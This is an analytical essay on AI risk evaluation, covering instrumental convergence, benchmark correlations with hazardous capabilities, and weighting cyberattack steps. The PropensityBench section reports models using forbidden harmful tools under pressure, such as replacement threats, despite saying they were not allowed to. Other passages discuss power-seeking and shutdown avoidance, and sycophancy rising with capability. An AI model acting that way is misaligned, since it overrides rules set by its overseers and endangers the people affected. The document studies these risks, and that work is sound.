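Even an agent that seeks power might not seek enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent could seek power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, to save whales.

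Gallow's result in *Instrumental Divergence* is similarly mixed. He finds that even randomly chosen desires bias a rational agent towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards preserving its desires. But according to Thorstad, Gallow doubts that disempowering humans would keep options open, because the agent would then have fewer others to interact with. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. He concludes that dangerous convergence is not supported by accounts based on making the goal more probable or by accounts based on how well an act fits the goal.

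Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because giving up a goal is not a failure to pursue a goal the agent has. A reply quoted in the LessWrong post on the paper is that developers will probably build AI systems that want to preserve their goals anyway, since humans are roughly like that. If so, the tendency would come from the design and not from rationality alone. This dispute matters less for acquiring resources, since an agent can use them whether or not its goals later change.

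Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, though he is sceptical of the argument that avoiding exploitation forces any advanced agent to do so. He then proves that several forms of power are convergent instrumental goals, but also that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. For example, an agent choosing between more money and more political influence might prefer either, depending on its goals.

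Tarsney expects the convergence thesis to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. In the extreme case, an agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would do at least as well as it would in any other position, whatever its goals. The thesis is therefore a better guide to the behavior of a system that might plausibly take over than to that of one deciding whether to ask its operator for a larger budget.

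These exchanges support a modest version of instrumental convergence. Power is useful for many goals, so developers should not assume that a capable agent is harmless because its goal sounds harmless. The exchanges do not establish that most capable agents will try to disempower humanity, which depends on how training shapes their goals.

### From motive to measurement

Even if the critics are wrong and capable agents will usually seek power, a general capability score would not necessarily show how dangerous they are. Instrumental convergence mostly concerns one factor in expected harm, the number of attempts, while a capability test provides evidence about another, the chance of success.

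The theorems define power by an agent's position in its environment and assume it acts perfectly from there. By this definition, a weak model and a strong one in the same position have the same power, so the theorems don't establish which skills an imperfect agent needs or how quickly its chances improve as those skills do. Bostrom similarly warns that convergent reasons do not make an agent's specific actions predictable. A tester who does not know which actions an agent would take cannot directly infer which tasks to test.

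In an invented example, a test gives equal weight to writing, mathematics, planning and hacking. Model E scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, while model F scores 0.6 on everything, so both average 0.6. Both seek more computing power, and the only way to get it is to hack into a data centre. If the hacking scores are success rates, F succeeds six times as often as E, although their average scores and motives are the same.

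The best reply is that a capable agent can often get around its weaknesses. Model E might earn money by writing, then hire a hacker or rent the computers legally, so its low hacking score doesn't prove it is safe. But model E needs good planning to organise this, and its planning score is lower than F's. This is a reason to weight planning heavily, which a plain average does not do.

General tests can also miss the skills that convergence makes important, because resources are only worth acquiring where they help. An agent answering a two-minute mathematics question gains nothing from money, allies or a second copy of itself. Similarly, in Turner and colleagues' theory, an agent that counts only the reward of its next state is as likely to prefer a room with few options as a room with many, if rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. A general test therefore needs long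 tasks in open-ended settings before its score can reflect how well a system acquires power. Weighting environments by simplicity makes this harder, because it gives almost no weight to those with markets, networks and people.

The convergence argument can also support risk weights. If almost every misaligned agent would need to avoid shutdown, acquire resources and influence people, then those are the tasks to weight heavily. Carlsmith's definition of advanced capabilities picks out tasks that bring power, for much the same reason. A tester who accepted convergence completely could still use a short list of tasks, and would have a better reason for choosing it.

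### Misuse and narrow systems

Instrumental convergence is about the goals of AI agents, and Tarsney notes that many but not all worries about catastrophic AI risk concern agents. When a person misuses a model, the person supplies the goal. A group planning to release a pathogen might need a model only to explain one laboratory step that keeps going wrong. A model that sought nothing and always accepted shutdown would be just as useful to them, so its danger depends on the uplift it gives them.

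General capability may still be a good proxy for misuse if the models with the most general knowledge also have the most knowledge of pathogens. But the theorems don't imply this correlation. It would depend on how developers train models, and it would need separate evidence.

Narrow systems are a harder case for a general measure. Omohundro's robot plays only chess, but it fits his definition of an intelligent system as one that acts in the world to accomplish its goal. It can reason about people unplugging it, so it already has a good deal of general ability. An ordinary chess program that searches only through board positions has no way to represent a plug. A program that designs proteins might also score close to zero on a general test and have no goals beyond its next output, yet help an expert make a more dangerous toxin. Evidence about agents' goals would not reveal this danger, so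 a tester would have to examine the program's skill at designing proteins.

### When a general measure would be enough

A general score could replace risk weights if four conditions held:

- The catastrophes that matter come from AI agents pursuing their own goals, or the score also tracks how much a model helps people who want to cause harm.
- The measure covers every system that could be dangerous, or testers assess narrow systems separately.
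- The test includes long tasks in settings where resources, influence and staying in operation are useful, and where other people resist.
- Models with similar general scores also have similar scores on the dangerous skills.

For these conditions to hold, general and dangerous capabilities only need to rise together; they don't need to be the same thing. Whether they do rise together is an empirical question about measured correlations. The fourth condition matters most when someone has to set a cutoff.

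Suppose, with invented numbers, that any model scoring 0.5 or more on hacking needs extra safeguards, and that hacking scores are always within 0.05 of general scores. A general cutoff of 0.45 would then catch every model that needs safeguards. It would also catch some that don't, but these would all score at least 0.4 on hacking, so little would be lost by adding safeguards to them too. If hacking scores could instead differ from general scores by 0.3, the cutoff would have to be 0.2, and it would catch some models that could not hack at all. Using the general score would then save testers little work, because they would still have to run the hacking test to find out which of those models were dangerous.

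## Do general benchmark scores predict dangerous capabilities?

A general cutoff could replace a hacking test if the two scores move together closely enough, which researchers can measure. Much of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's benchmark results into one number and draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

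General scores like this one track overall AI capability well from year to year. They are worse at ranking models released within a few months of each other, and they may not reflect a sudden gain in one field.

### How Epoch fits the index

As Epoch AI explains in its *Methodology*, the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the core formula, which assumes that a single number can describe how capable a model is:

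Predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which depends on how widely its questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73%, and one at 160 should score 88%. If the slope were 0.3, the two models would score 95% and nearly 100%, so the benchmark would hardly distinguish them.

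Epoch chooses the values of C, D and α that best fit models' actual scores. Not every model has to take every benchmark, because Epoch can compare the difficulty of two benchmarks using the models that took both. A model needs at least four results to get a general score. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

This procedure also weights the benchmarks, although nobody sets the weights by hand. In the least-squares version, which Epoch still uses for its single-field indices, a small change in one benchmark result moves the model's capability estimate in proportion to α × p × (1 − p), where α is the benchmark's slope and p is the predicted score. If two benchmarks have the same slope, one on which the model scores 50% counts about 13 times as much as one on which it scores 98%, so a chess benchmark that the model half solves would count far more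 than a hacking benchmark that it has nearly mastered.

These weights reflect statistical signal, and neither they nor the choice of benchmarks accounts for harm. Epoch AI aims for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, meaning that models can still score higher. It also warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so it can predict hacking ability only if that ability correlates with other skills.

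### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 15 benchmarks, each pair of which had at least five models in common. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. The small gap suggests that much of what makes a model good at mathematics also makes it good at coding. However, the categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, so the figures provide little direct evidence about weapons or persuasion.

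Epoch also warns that these correlations depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Newer models have usually been trained with more computing power and do better on almost everything. Scores on any two benchmarks with results from 2019 to 2025 will therefore tend to correlate, even if the benchmarks rank current models differently.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Three old models and three new ones take two tests, and every new model beats every old one on both. Within each generation, the models' order on one test is the reverse of their order on the other. The rank correlation between the tests is −1 within each generation but 0.54 across all six models.

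### When the weights stop mattering

If all tasks were strongly correlated, testers could stop arguing about weights, because almost any combination of tasks would give nearly the same ranking. The algebra is short. Suppose one tester adds up k tasks and another adds up k different tasks, every task has a variance of 1, and every pair of tasks has a correlation of r. Each total then has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r. The covariance between the two totals is k²r, because there are k² pairs with one task from each. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the totals:

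Correlation = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If every pair of tasks correlates at r, the total scores on two ten-task tests correlate at 0.96 when r is 0.7 and at 0.71 when r is 0.2. The same reasoning applies when a tester wants to predict the score on a single dangerous task from ten general ones.

| Comparison | r = 0.7 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One task with one other task | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| One task with ten others | 0.82 | 0.38 |
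| Ten tasks with ten others | 0.96 | 0.71 |

The formula assumes that dangerous tasks correlate with general tasks as strongly as they do with each other. Under that assumption, Epoch's medians, which are close to the 0.7 column, seem to favour leaving the weights alone. If dangerous tasks instead form a cluster, with correlations of 0.79 inside each group and 0.68 between the groups, the total score on ten dangerous tasks and the total on ten general tasks correlate at only 0.84. Adding more tasks cannot raise that correlation above 0.86 (0.68/0.79).

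At a correlation of 0.84, models with the same general total would still differ a good deal on the dangerous total, with a standard deviation about 54% as large as the one across all models. At 0.96, the figure would be 28%. How much either spread matters depends on where the cutoff is and how bad it would be to miss a dangerous model. These percentages are only illustrative because Epoch's figures are rank correlations from a pool of models that spans several years.

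### Hazardous knowledge

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) directly tested the link between general benchmark scores and dangerous knowledge, although they were mainly asking whether supposed safety benchmarks measured anything other than general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve general benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, and they used it as each model's capabilities score.

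Ren and colleagues then compared this score with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. The rank correlations were −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cybersecurity. They scored every test so that higher meant safer, so the negative correlations mean that more capable models tended to know more that could help someone cause harm. The correlations with computing power used in training were just as strong, at −0.911 for biology, for example.

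These correlations are close to what the formula predicts if hazardous knowledge is just another general skill. The general benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average. At that value, one extra task should correlate at about 0.81 with the total score on twelve others, and the hazardous-knowledge tests correlated at 0.81 to 0.88. On this evidence, a tester could have predicted which models knew the most about pathogens from their general benchmark scores alone.

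The study is now mostly of historical interest, and its sample made a strong correlation likely because it mostly compared weak models with strong ones. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time. WMDP also tests knowledge, and answering a question about a virus is different from guiding someone through a laboratory procedure. If a developer deliberately removes hazardous knowledge from a model, an effect WMDP was partly designed to measure, the model's general score would overstate its danger.

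Newer work gives some support to the result for biology and chemistry. Researchers outside Epoch extended the index to score each model on four abilities instead of one, with each benchmark drawing on them in different proportions. They named the abilities fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and an older kind of question answering, based on the benchmarks that best define each one. The WMDP chemistry and biology questions are among the benchmarks that define the scientific ability, along with graduate-level science questions and research-level mathematics. A science score may therefore predict hazardous knowledge better than a general one.

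The four-ability version also predicted left-out scores better than a single index did. But the researchers had results for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks, and their method gave a stable answer only after they added assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family usually improves on the last. None of the four abilities is specific to hacking, so the four-ability version would not isolate the skill that has caused the most concern in 2026.

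### Ranking models from the same season

Models released around the same time differ much less in general ability than models released years apart, so the same amount of scatter can hide the relationship between general and dangerous capabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that general and dangerous scores correlate at 0.96 across all years. If the models from one season vary only a quarter as much in general ability, with the same scatter around the same trend, their scores correlate at about 0.65.

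Uncertainty in the scores makes ranking models even harder. On the general index, Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at 155.6, with a 90% interval of 152.3 to 163.1, and Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) at 156.3, with an interval of 153.5 to 163.9. The two models probably share some of that uncertainty, so the gap between them may be better known than the overlapping intervals suggest. Still, the interval for Opus 4.7 is more than 10 points wide. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that width equals almost nine months of progress.

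Families of models also have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Anthropic's Claude models with their general scores. Most generations did better than expected at software engineering. Earlier generations did noticeably worse at mathematics, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. Ho and colleagues also found patterns in the errors of the one-number model, and a closely related Epoch analysis describes a second dimension of capability, called "Claudiness". Software engineering is closer to hacking than mathematics is, so this kind of difference could matter for safety even between models with the same general score.

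### A leap in one field

Claude Mythos Preview is the main test of whether a general score can miss a leap in a dangerous capability. Anthropic gave it to a limited group of partners in April 2026 and described it as a leap in finding software vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, the version given to partners was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

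Even people looking only at cyber tests could easily miss the leap. Some early comparisons used a weaker internal version of Mythos Preview, which performed very close to GPT-5.5. Several benchmarks were also near saturation, so the stronger version had little room to score higher. The difference became clearer after other researchers released harder benchmarks in which models have to build working attacks on browsers and operating systems. The index mostly measures this ability to exploit known flaws, and Epoch could find no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code.

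Other analysts were less sure how large the leap was. *How good is Mythos?* leaves open whether, on one group of tests, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were exactly on trend or several months ahead of it. Tests that imitate a full attack are more informative. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in at least one of ten attempts.

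This would count against general scores only if the model looked ordinary on a general index. That is hard to check on Epoch's scale, because the early version of Mythos Preview has a cyber score but no general one, but Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index. When it later assessed Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through its leading models up to Opus 4.6 and found that they had gained about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above this line, or about 5 months of progress. Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was only about 1 point above the line.

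A general index also showed a leap, and the difference between 5 and 7 months is well within the uncertainty of the cyber estimate. The two figures are also not strictly comparable, because Anthropic's index uses a different mix of benchmarks, some of them internal, and its trend line covers only eight Anthropic models. If that mix includes many coding or security tests, the general score would partly reflect the same leap in hacking. Epoch also rescales its cyber index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the cyber index can show a sudden jump but not whether hacking has improved faster than other skills over several years.

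Mythos Preview is therefore weaker evidence against general scores than the 7-month figure alone suggests. But a general score that is 5 months ahead does not show which skill has improved. A model that had improved greatly in theorem proving could have had the same score, and the right response would have been quite different. Anyone deciding whether hospitals should hurry to patch their software would still have needed the cyber tests.

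Later models fit the same pattern. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on the same day in June. Epoch's general score for Fable 5 is 161.0, 11 points above GPT-5 after about ten months, which is close to the long-run rate. But on a hacking test of complete attack scenarios, the two Mythos models were still well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%.

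General scores have a better record of predicting performance on long, varied tasks. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Ho and colleagues' index predicted these time horizons better than the median single benchmark, which explained 62% of the variation. A few benchmarks did better than the index, but each had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, so this may have been chance.

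Forecasts made from a general score are also useful because they can be publicly proved wrong. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses Anthropic's version of the index to predict that Mythos Preview has a time horizon of 40.3 hours at a 50% success rate and 5.5 hours at an 80% rate. METR's longest task takes 30 hours, so its tests could not confirm the first number, but they could check the second. A correct forecast would be good evidence about a model's general ability to sustain long projects, which many dangerous activities require, but weaker evidence about whether it could carry out any particular dangerous activity.

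### Propensity

The evidence so far concerns what models can do. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) examined what they tend to do when they have access to a dangerous tool. It tested 12 models on 5,874 simulated tasks covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation. Each task offered a safe tool and a forbidden one, and the instructions explained that both would achieve the same goal but the forbidden one would cause harm. The researchers made the safe tool return an error every time, then sent up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, such as a tighter deadline or a threat to replace the agent, and counted how often each model used the forbidden tool.

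The rates ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pressure raised the average from 18.6% to 46.9%. When asked directly, the models said in more than 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the tool, so a test of whether they understood the rules would have found almost nothing wrong. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name also raised the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the warnings about the tool's consequences stayed the same.

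Sehwag and colleagues compared these rates with each model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, to see whether the rates followed general capability. The correlation was close to zero, at about 0.10, and their chart caption and text are inconsistent about whether the more capable models were slightly safer or slightly less safe. With only 12 models, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship could still exist in either direction. Popularity with voters is also only a rough measure of capability.

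On some other tests of propensity, more capable models scored worse. Ren and colleagues found that sycophancy, the habit of repeating whatever answer the user prefers, increased as chat models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.668 on a scale where higher means safer. The correlation was −0.461 in a set of text-based adventure games that measure power-seeking, though scores differed little between models. The relationship between propensity and capability therefore seems to depend on the tendency being tested and on how developers train their models, and testers cannot assume that the two are unrelated.

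Differences in how often models attempt harm can matter as much as differences in skill, because expected harm depends on both the number of attempts and their chance of success. Two models with the same hacking ability would pose very different risks if one were 7.5 times as likely to try, the ratio between the highest and lowest rates in PropensityBench. These rates don't estimate how often a model would misbehave in real use, since few real tasks can be finished only with a forbidden tool. But they show that a general score could perfectly predict what a model can do and still leave out most of what separates a safe model from a dangerous one.

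## How can weights be worked out from the steps that lead to large-scale harm?

Tests of particular dangerous skills can reveal differences that a general score hides, but a tester who runs several of them still has to decide how much each one counts. One way is to set out the steps that lead to a harm and calculate how much the harm would grow if AI systems got better at each step. A task's risk weight is then the rate at which expected harm rises with the score on that task:

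Risk weight of task i = ∂H/∂sᵢ

H is expected harm, sᵢ is the score on task i, and ∂ means that sᵢ changes slightly while every other score stays the same. If raising a hacking score from 0.50 to 0.51 would add 3 units of expected harm a year, the weight on hacking at that point is 3/0.01, or 300.

A better score could raise any of the three factors in expected harm. Analysts usually break down the chance of success in the most detail, because an attack is a sequence of steps and AI may help with some of them far more than others.

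### Steps that must all succeed

If an attacker has to complete every step, the chances multiply:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of completing a step, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. In a hypothetical three-step attack with chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the overall chance of success is 0.045, or 4.5%. The overall chance rises with each step's chance at a rate equal to the product of the other steps' chances. This rate is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the third step but only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the first. Dividing each rate by the sum of all three gives the normalised weights.

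| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance at first** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.5% |
| Rate | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.45 | |
| Normalised weight | 8% | 15% | 76% | |
| **Chance later** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 36% |
| Rate | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.45 | |
| Normalised weight | 25% | 46% | 29% | |

At first the third step is the bottleneck and has about three quarters of the weight. Once AI raises that step's chance of success to 0.8, the second step has the largest weight, even though its own chance of success hasn't changed. A tester who kept the old weights would still treat the third step as five times as important as the second, although a gain on the third would now add less to the overall risk than the same gain on the second.

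Normalising also hides the rise in the total. The third step's rate is 0.45 in both cases, and its share falls only because the other two rates have risen. The three rates add up to 0.59 at first and 1.57 later, so the same small gain on every step now adds over two and a half times as much to the attacker's chance of success.

Weights also miss the extra risk when several steps improve together. Suppose the second step rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the third rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Weights based on the original rates give an overall chance of about 40%, but the true figure is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. New models tend to improve on many tasks at once, so a weighted sum tends to understate how much more dangerous they are. Where testers can estimate the chance of each step, they should multiply the chances instead of adding weighted scores.

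The weights also depend on whether gains are measured proportionally or in percentage points. A 10% proportional gain at any one step (0.9 to 0.99, 0.5 to 0.55 or 0.1 to 0.11) raises the overall chance to 4.95%, so the three steps count equally on that scale. If gains are measured in percentage points, the third step counts nine times as much as the first. The right scale depends on how a better test score changes an attacker's chances in practice, so the tester also needs to know how fast each step's chance rises with the score.

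Suppose 20 groups a year attempt the original attack and a success causes 1,000 units of harm, so that expected harm is 900 units a year. If a gain of 0.1 on a hacking test raises the third step's chance of success from 0.10 to 0.12, it adds 180 units. If the same gain on a writing test raises the first step's chance from 0.90 to 0.95, it adds 50. A task that helps with several steps or several kinds of attack is weighted by the sum of its effects. There is little data on how test scores translate into real attackers' chances of success, so analysts mostly rely on experts' estimates.

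### Importance measures in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a severe accident from the chances that valves, pumps and other parts will fail. A part's Birnbaum importance, a measure the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum published in 1969, is the rate at which accident risk rises with that part's chance of failing. The calculation is the same as the one above, with a part's failure in place of an attacker's success at a step.

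A step's weight under Birnbaum importance does not depend on the step's own chance of success. If three steps had chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0, the third would get all the weight. A tester following these weights would ignore progress on the first two steps, even though that progress would matter as soon as somebody found a way past the third.

Nuclear analysts therefore use other measures as well. Risk achievement worth is how many times higher the risk would be if a part were certain to fail. For the original three steps, it is about 1.1, 2 and 10. Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the risk that involves the part failing. In a single chain it is 100% for every step, because the attack needs all three, so defenders can stop it by blocking any one. Risk achievement worth is more useful to AI testers, because it measures how much the risk would rise if a model mastered one step completely.

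### Alternative routes

Attackers, unlike pumps, can look for another way in when defenders block the usual one. If two routes lead to the same result and the attacker can try both, the attacker fails only if both fail:

P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If an attacker tries two routes with invented success chances of 0.6 and 0.3, and the outcomes are independent, at least one route works 72% of the time. Raising one route's chance raises the overall chance at a rate equal to the chance that the other route fails, which is 0.7 for the better route and 0.4 for the worse one. The better route therefore gets more weight, unlike in a chain of required steps, where the weakest step gets the most. If the attacker can make only one attempt and always picks the better route, improving the worse route adds nothing until it overtakes the other.

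Effective security measures also change these weights, and can make a skill that seemed to matter little the main concern. Suppose defenders cut the better route's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1. The attacker's overall chance falls to 37%, but the weight on the other route rises from 0.4 to 0.9.

### SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this kind of analysis into a procedure. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, and their method has six steps:

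1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI.
4. Choose evidence, usually benchmarks, that could indicate how much AI helps.
5. Estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model able to solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
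6. Combine the estimates by simulation, drawing values repeatedly from the range that the experts thought plausible.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateurs' phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states, and measured harm in dollars. They took the attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every tactic in a scenario. They did not re-estimate steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. This saves a lot of work and changes the result little, because raising one step's chance from 85% to 100% increases the overall chance of success by at most 18%.

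The researchers considered 24 sets of cyber tests or more specialised security benchmarks and used two: Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, so the experts had to infer from hacking skill how much a model would help with phishing. Phishing was the scenario with the largest increase in risk from the AI of the time.

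With the best models of late 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it was higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks. It fell below the baseline for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms, and a language model simulating various experts supplied the other eight. The simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers somewhat. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very costly outcomes and lowered the average. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI reduces these risks.

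To explain the increases, Murray and colleagues divided each one among its factors on a logarithmic scale, so that a factor's share depends on how many times larger it became. In the invented three-step attack, suppose the chances rise from 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.95, 0.6 and 0.3. The overall chance becomes 3.8 times as high, and the three steps account for about 4%, 14% and 82% of the increase on this scale. These shares describe past improvement, whereas risk weights describe how much the next improvement would matter. A step that accounts for most of the past growth could have little weight from now on because it has already improved so much.

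The largest increase came from different factors across the nine scenarios, but never from the number of attempts per attacker. Among the tactics, the estimated chances of getting into a system, running malicious code and carrying out the final damaging act rose the most overall, though the chance of getting in fell in some scenarios. If these results are even roughly right, no single set of weights on hacking skills would suit all nine scenarios.

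The results also varied with target size. As AI improved, more attackers targeted small companies, but hardly any more targeted large ones. For critical infrastructure, the number of attackers rose faster for large facilities than for small ones, although successful attacks on large facilities rose more slowly. These differences matter for catastrophic risk because the damage from a successful attack depends heavily on whether AI lets weaker groups attack larger targets.

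Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and there are at least two reasons for caution besides the quality of the estimates. First, analysts can add a small probability, or "leak" term, for pathways they have not modelled, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity. Second, the choice of scenarios favoured attacks that have been common in the past. Murray and colleagues defend this on the grounds that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but a catastrophe might well come from an attack that has never happened. Such an attack would have a baseline of zero, so the estimated risk would be zero whatever uplift the baseline was multiplied by.

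The other reason is dependence between steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all attackers are skilled and have a 0.9 chance at each of two steps, while the rest have a 0.1 chance at each. The average chance is 0.5 per step, but the overall chance of completing both is 0.41, because the people who complete the first step are mostly skilled. Multiplying the two averages would give only 0.25. SaferAI deals with this by asking for each step's chance given success at the previous one. Here the second chance would be 0.82, and 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41.

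However, the weights are still wrong. The first step would get 62% and the second 38%, although they are equally hard, and asking about them in the opposite order would swap the weights. Chances estimated this way are good enough for estimating the overall risk but not, on their own, for dividing the weight among correlated steps.

### Weighting steps by cost

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) examine the cost of each phase of an attack. They argue that AI's main danger in cybersecurity is that it could make expensive phases cheap. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of attacks, as statisticians track inflation by pricing a basket of goods. They drew on over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven types of attack that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

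To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 major historical attacks, including WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts assumed that a Google security expert of average skill would do the work without AI. The researchers converted working days into dollars at $500,000 a year and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

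On average, preparing the attack tools took about 36% of the resources and researching the target about 19%. The final phase, when attackers carry out their objective, averaged $525,000 among the attacks where it was a bottleneck, but only $16,500 when SolarWinds was excluded. With so few cases, a single attack can change a weight substantially.

The costs of an attack's phases add up, whereas their chances of success multiply, so a phase's share of the total cost can be used directly as its weight. If the average shares are treated as describing a single attack, preparation takes 36% of the resources, and halving its cost makes the attack 18% cheaper. The weights then need updating, because preparation would take 18 of the remaining 82 units, or 22%, and research on the target would overtake it at 23%.

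Weighting test results by each attack phase's share of resources can lead to very different conclusions from the raw results. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model long since overtaken, on 50 hacking challenges. It did best at avoiding detection, with a 40% success rate, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, with about 6%. Avoiding detection matters mainly in the two phases after the break-in, when attackers install their software and control it remotely. Those phases took under 10% of the resources in the historical attacks, so weighting by resources would discount the model's best result.

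How much weight hiding should get depends on the attacker. Hiding may be easy for a Google security expert and beyond an amateur's ability, so cost shares based on the expert would give it too little weight when testers are worried about amateurs. Cost shares can also miss unreliable steps. A step that costs almost nothing but works one time in ten would not count as a bottleneck under the 10% rule, though it would dominate a calculation based on chances of success. Murray and colleagues prefer chances because costs mix money, time and knowledge, but they accept that costs may give a simpler idea of uplift and treat the two approaches as complementary.

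The framework also weights attack techniques by prevalence, or how often they appear in real incidents. Prevalence partly reflects the number of attempts, one of the three factors in expected harm, but it doesn't measure damage. Among attempts to use AI, prevalence also depends partly on what AI could already do well, so a technique that becomes possible only with the next model would start with a low weight.

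### A threshold based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues use SaferAI's approach to propose a minimum threshold that all developers could share. For each type of cyberattack, they estimate the expected harm with AI help and subtract the expected harm without it. They also multiply by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for access limited to selected users, and can be higher for a model that anyone can download and modify.

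Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion to that. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure that a California law applies to single incidents. To stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut dangerous users' access to about 1.5% of what public release would allow. The $68 billion is only a rough guide, because most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions and the $500 billion estimate has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

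About 73% of the added harm comes from low-skill crime, such as phishing and common malware. Dollar-based weights would therefore favour skills that lead to many small thefts over skills that could shut down a power grid. To weight for catastrophic risk, a tester would have to count only incidents above some size, which would change the weights considerably.

The calculation leaves out any help that AI gives defenders, and Anterola and colleagues note that this help is likely to be greatest against low-skill crime. If defensive AI cancelled half of the low-skill crime part, the total would fall to about $43 billion. Cancelling all of it would leave about $18 billion, still far above the reference figure. This would shift weight towards the skills that more capable attackers use.

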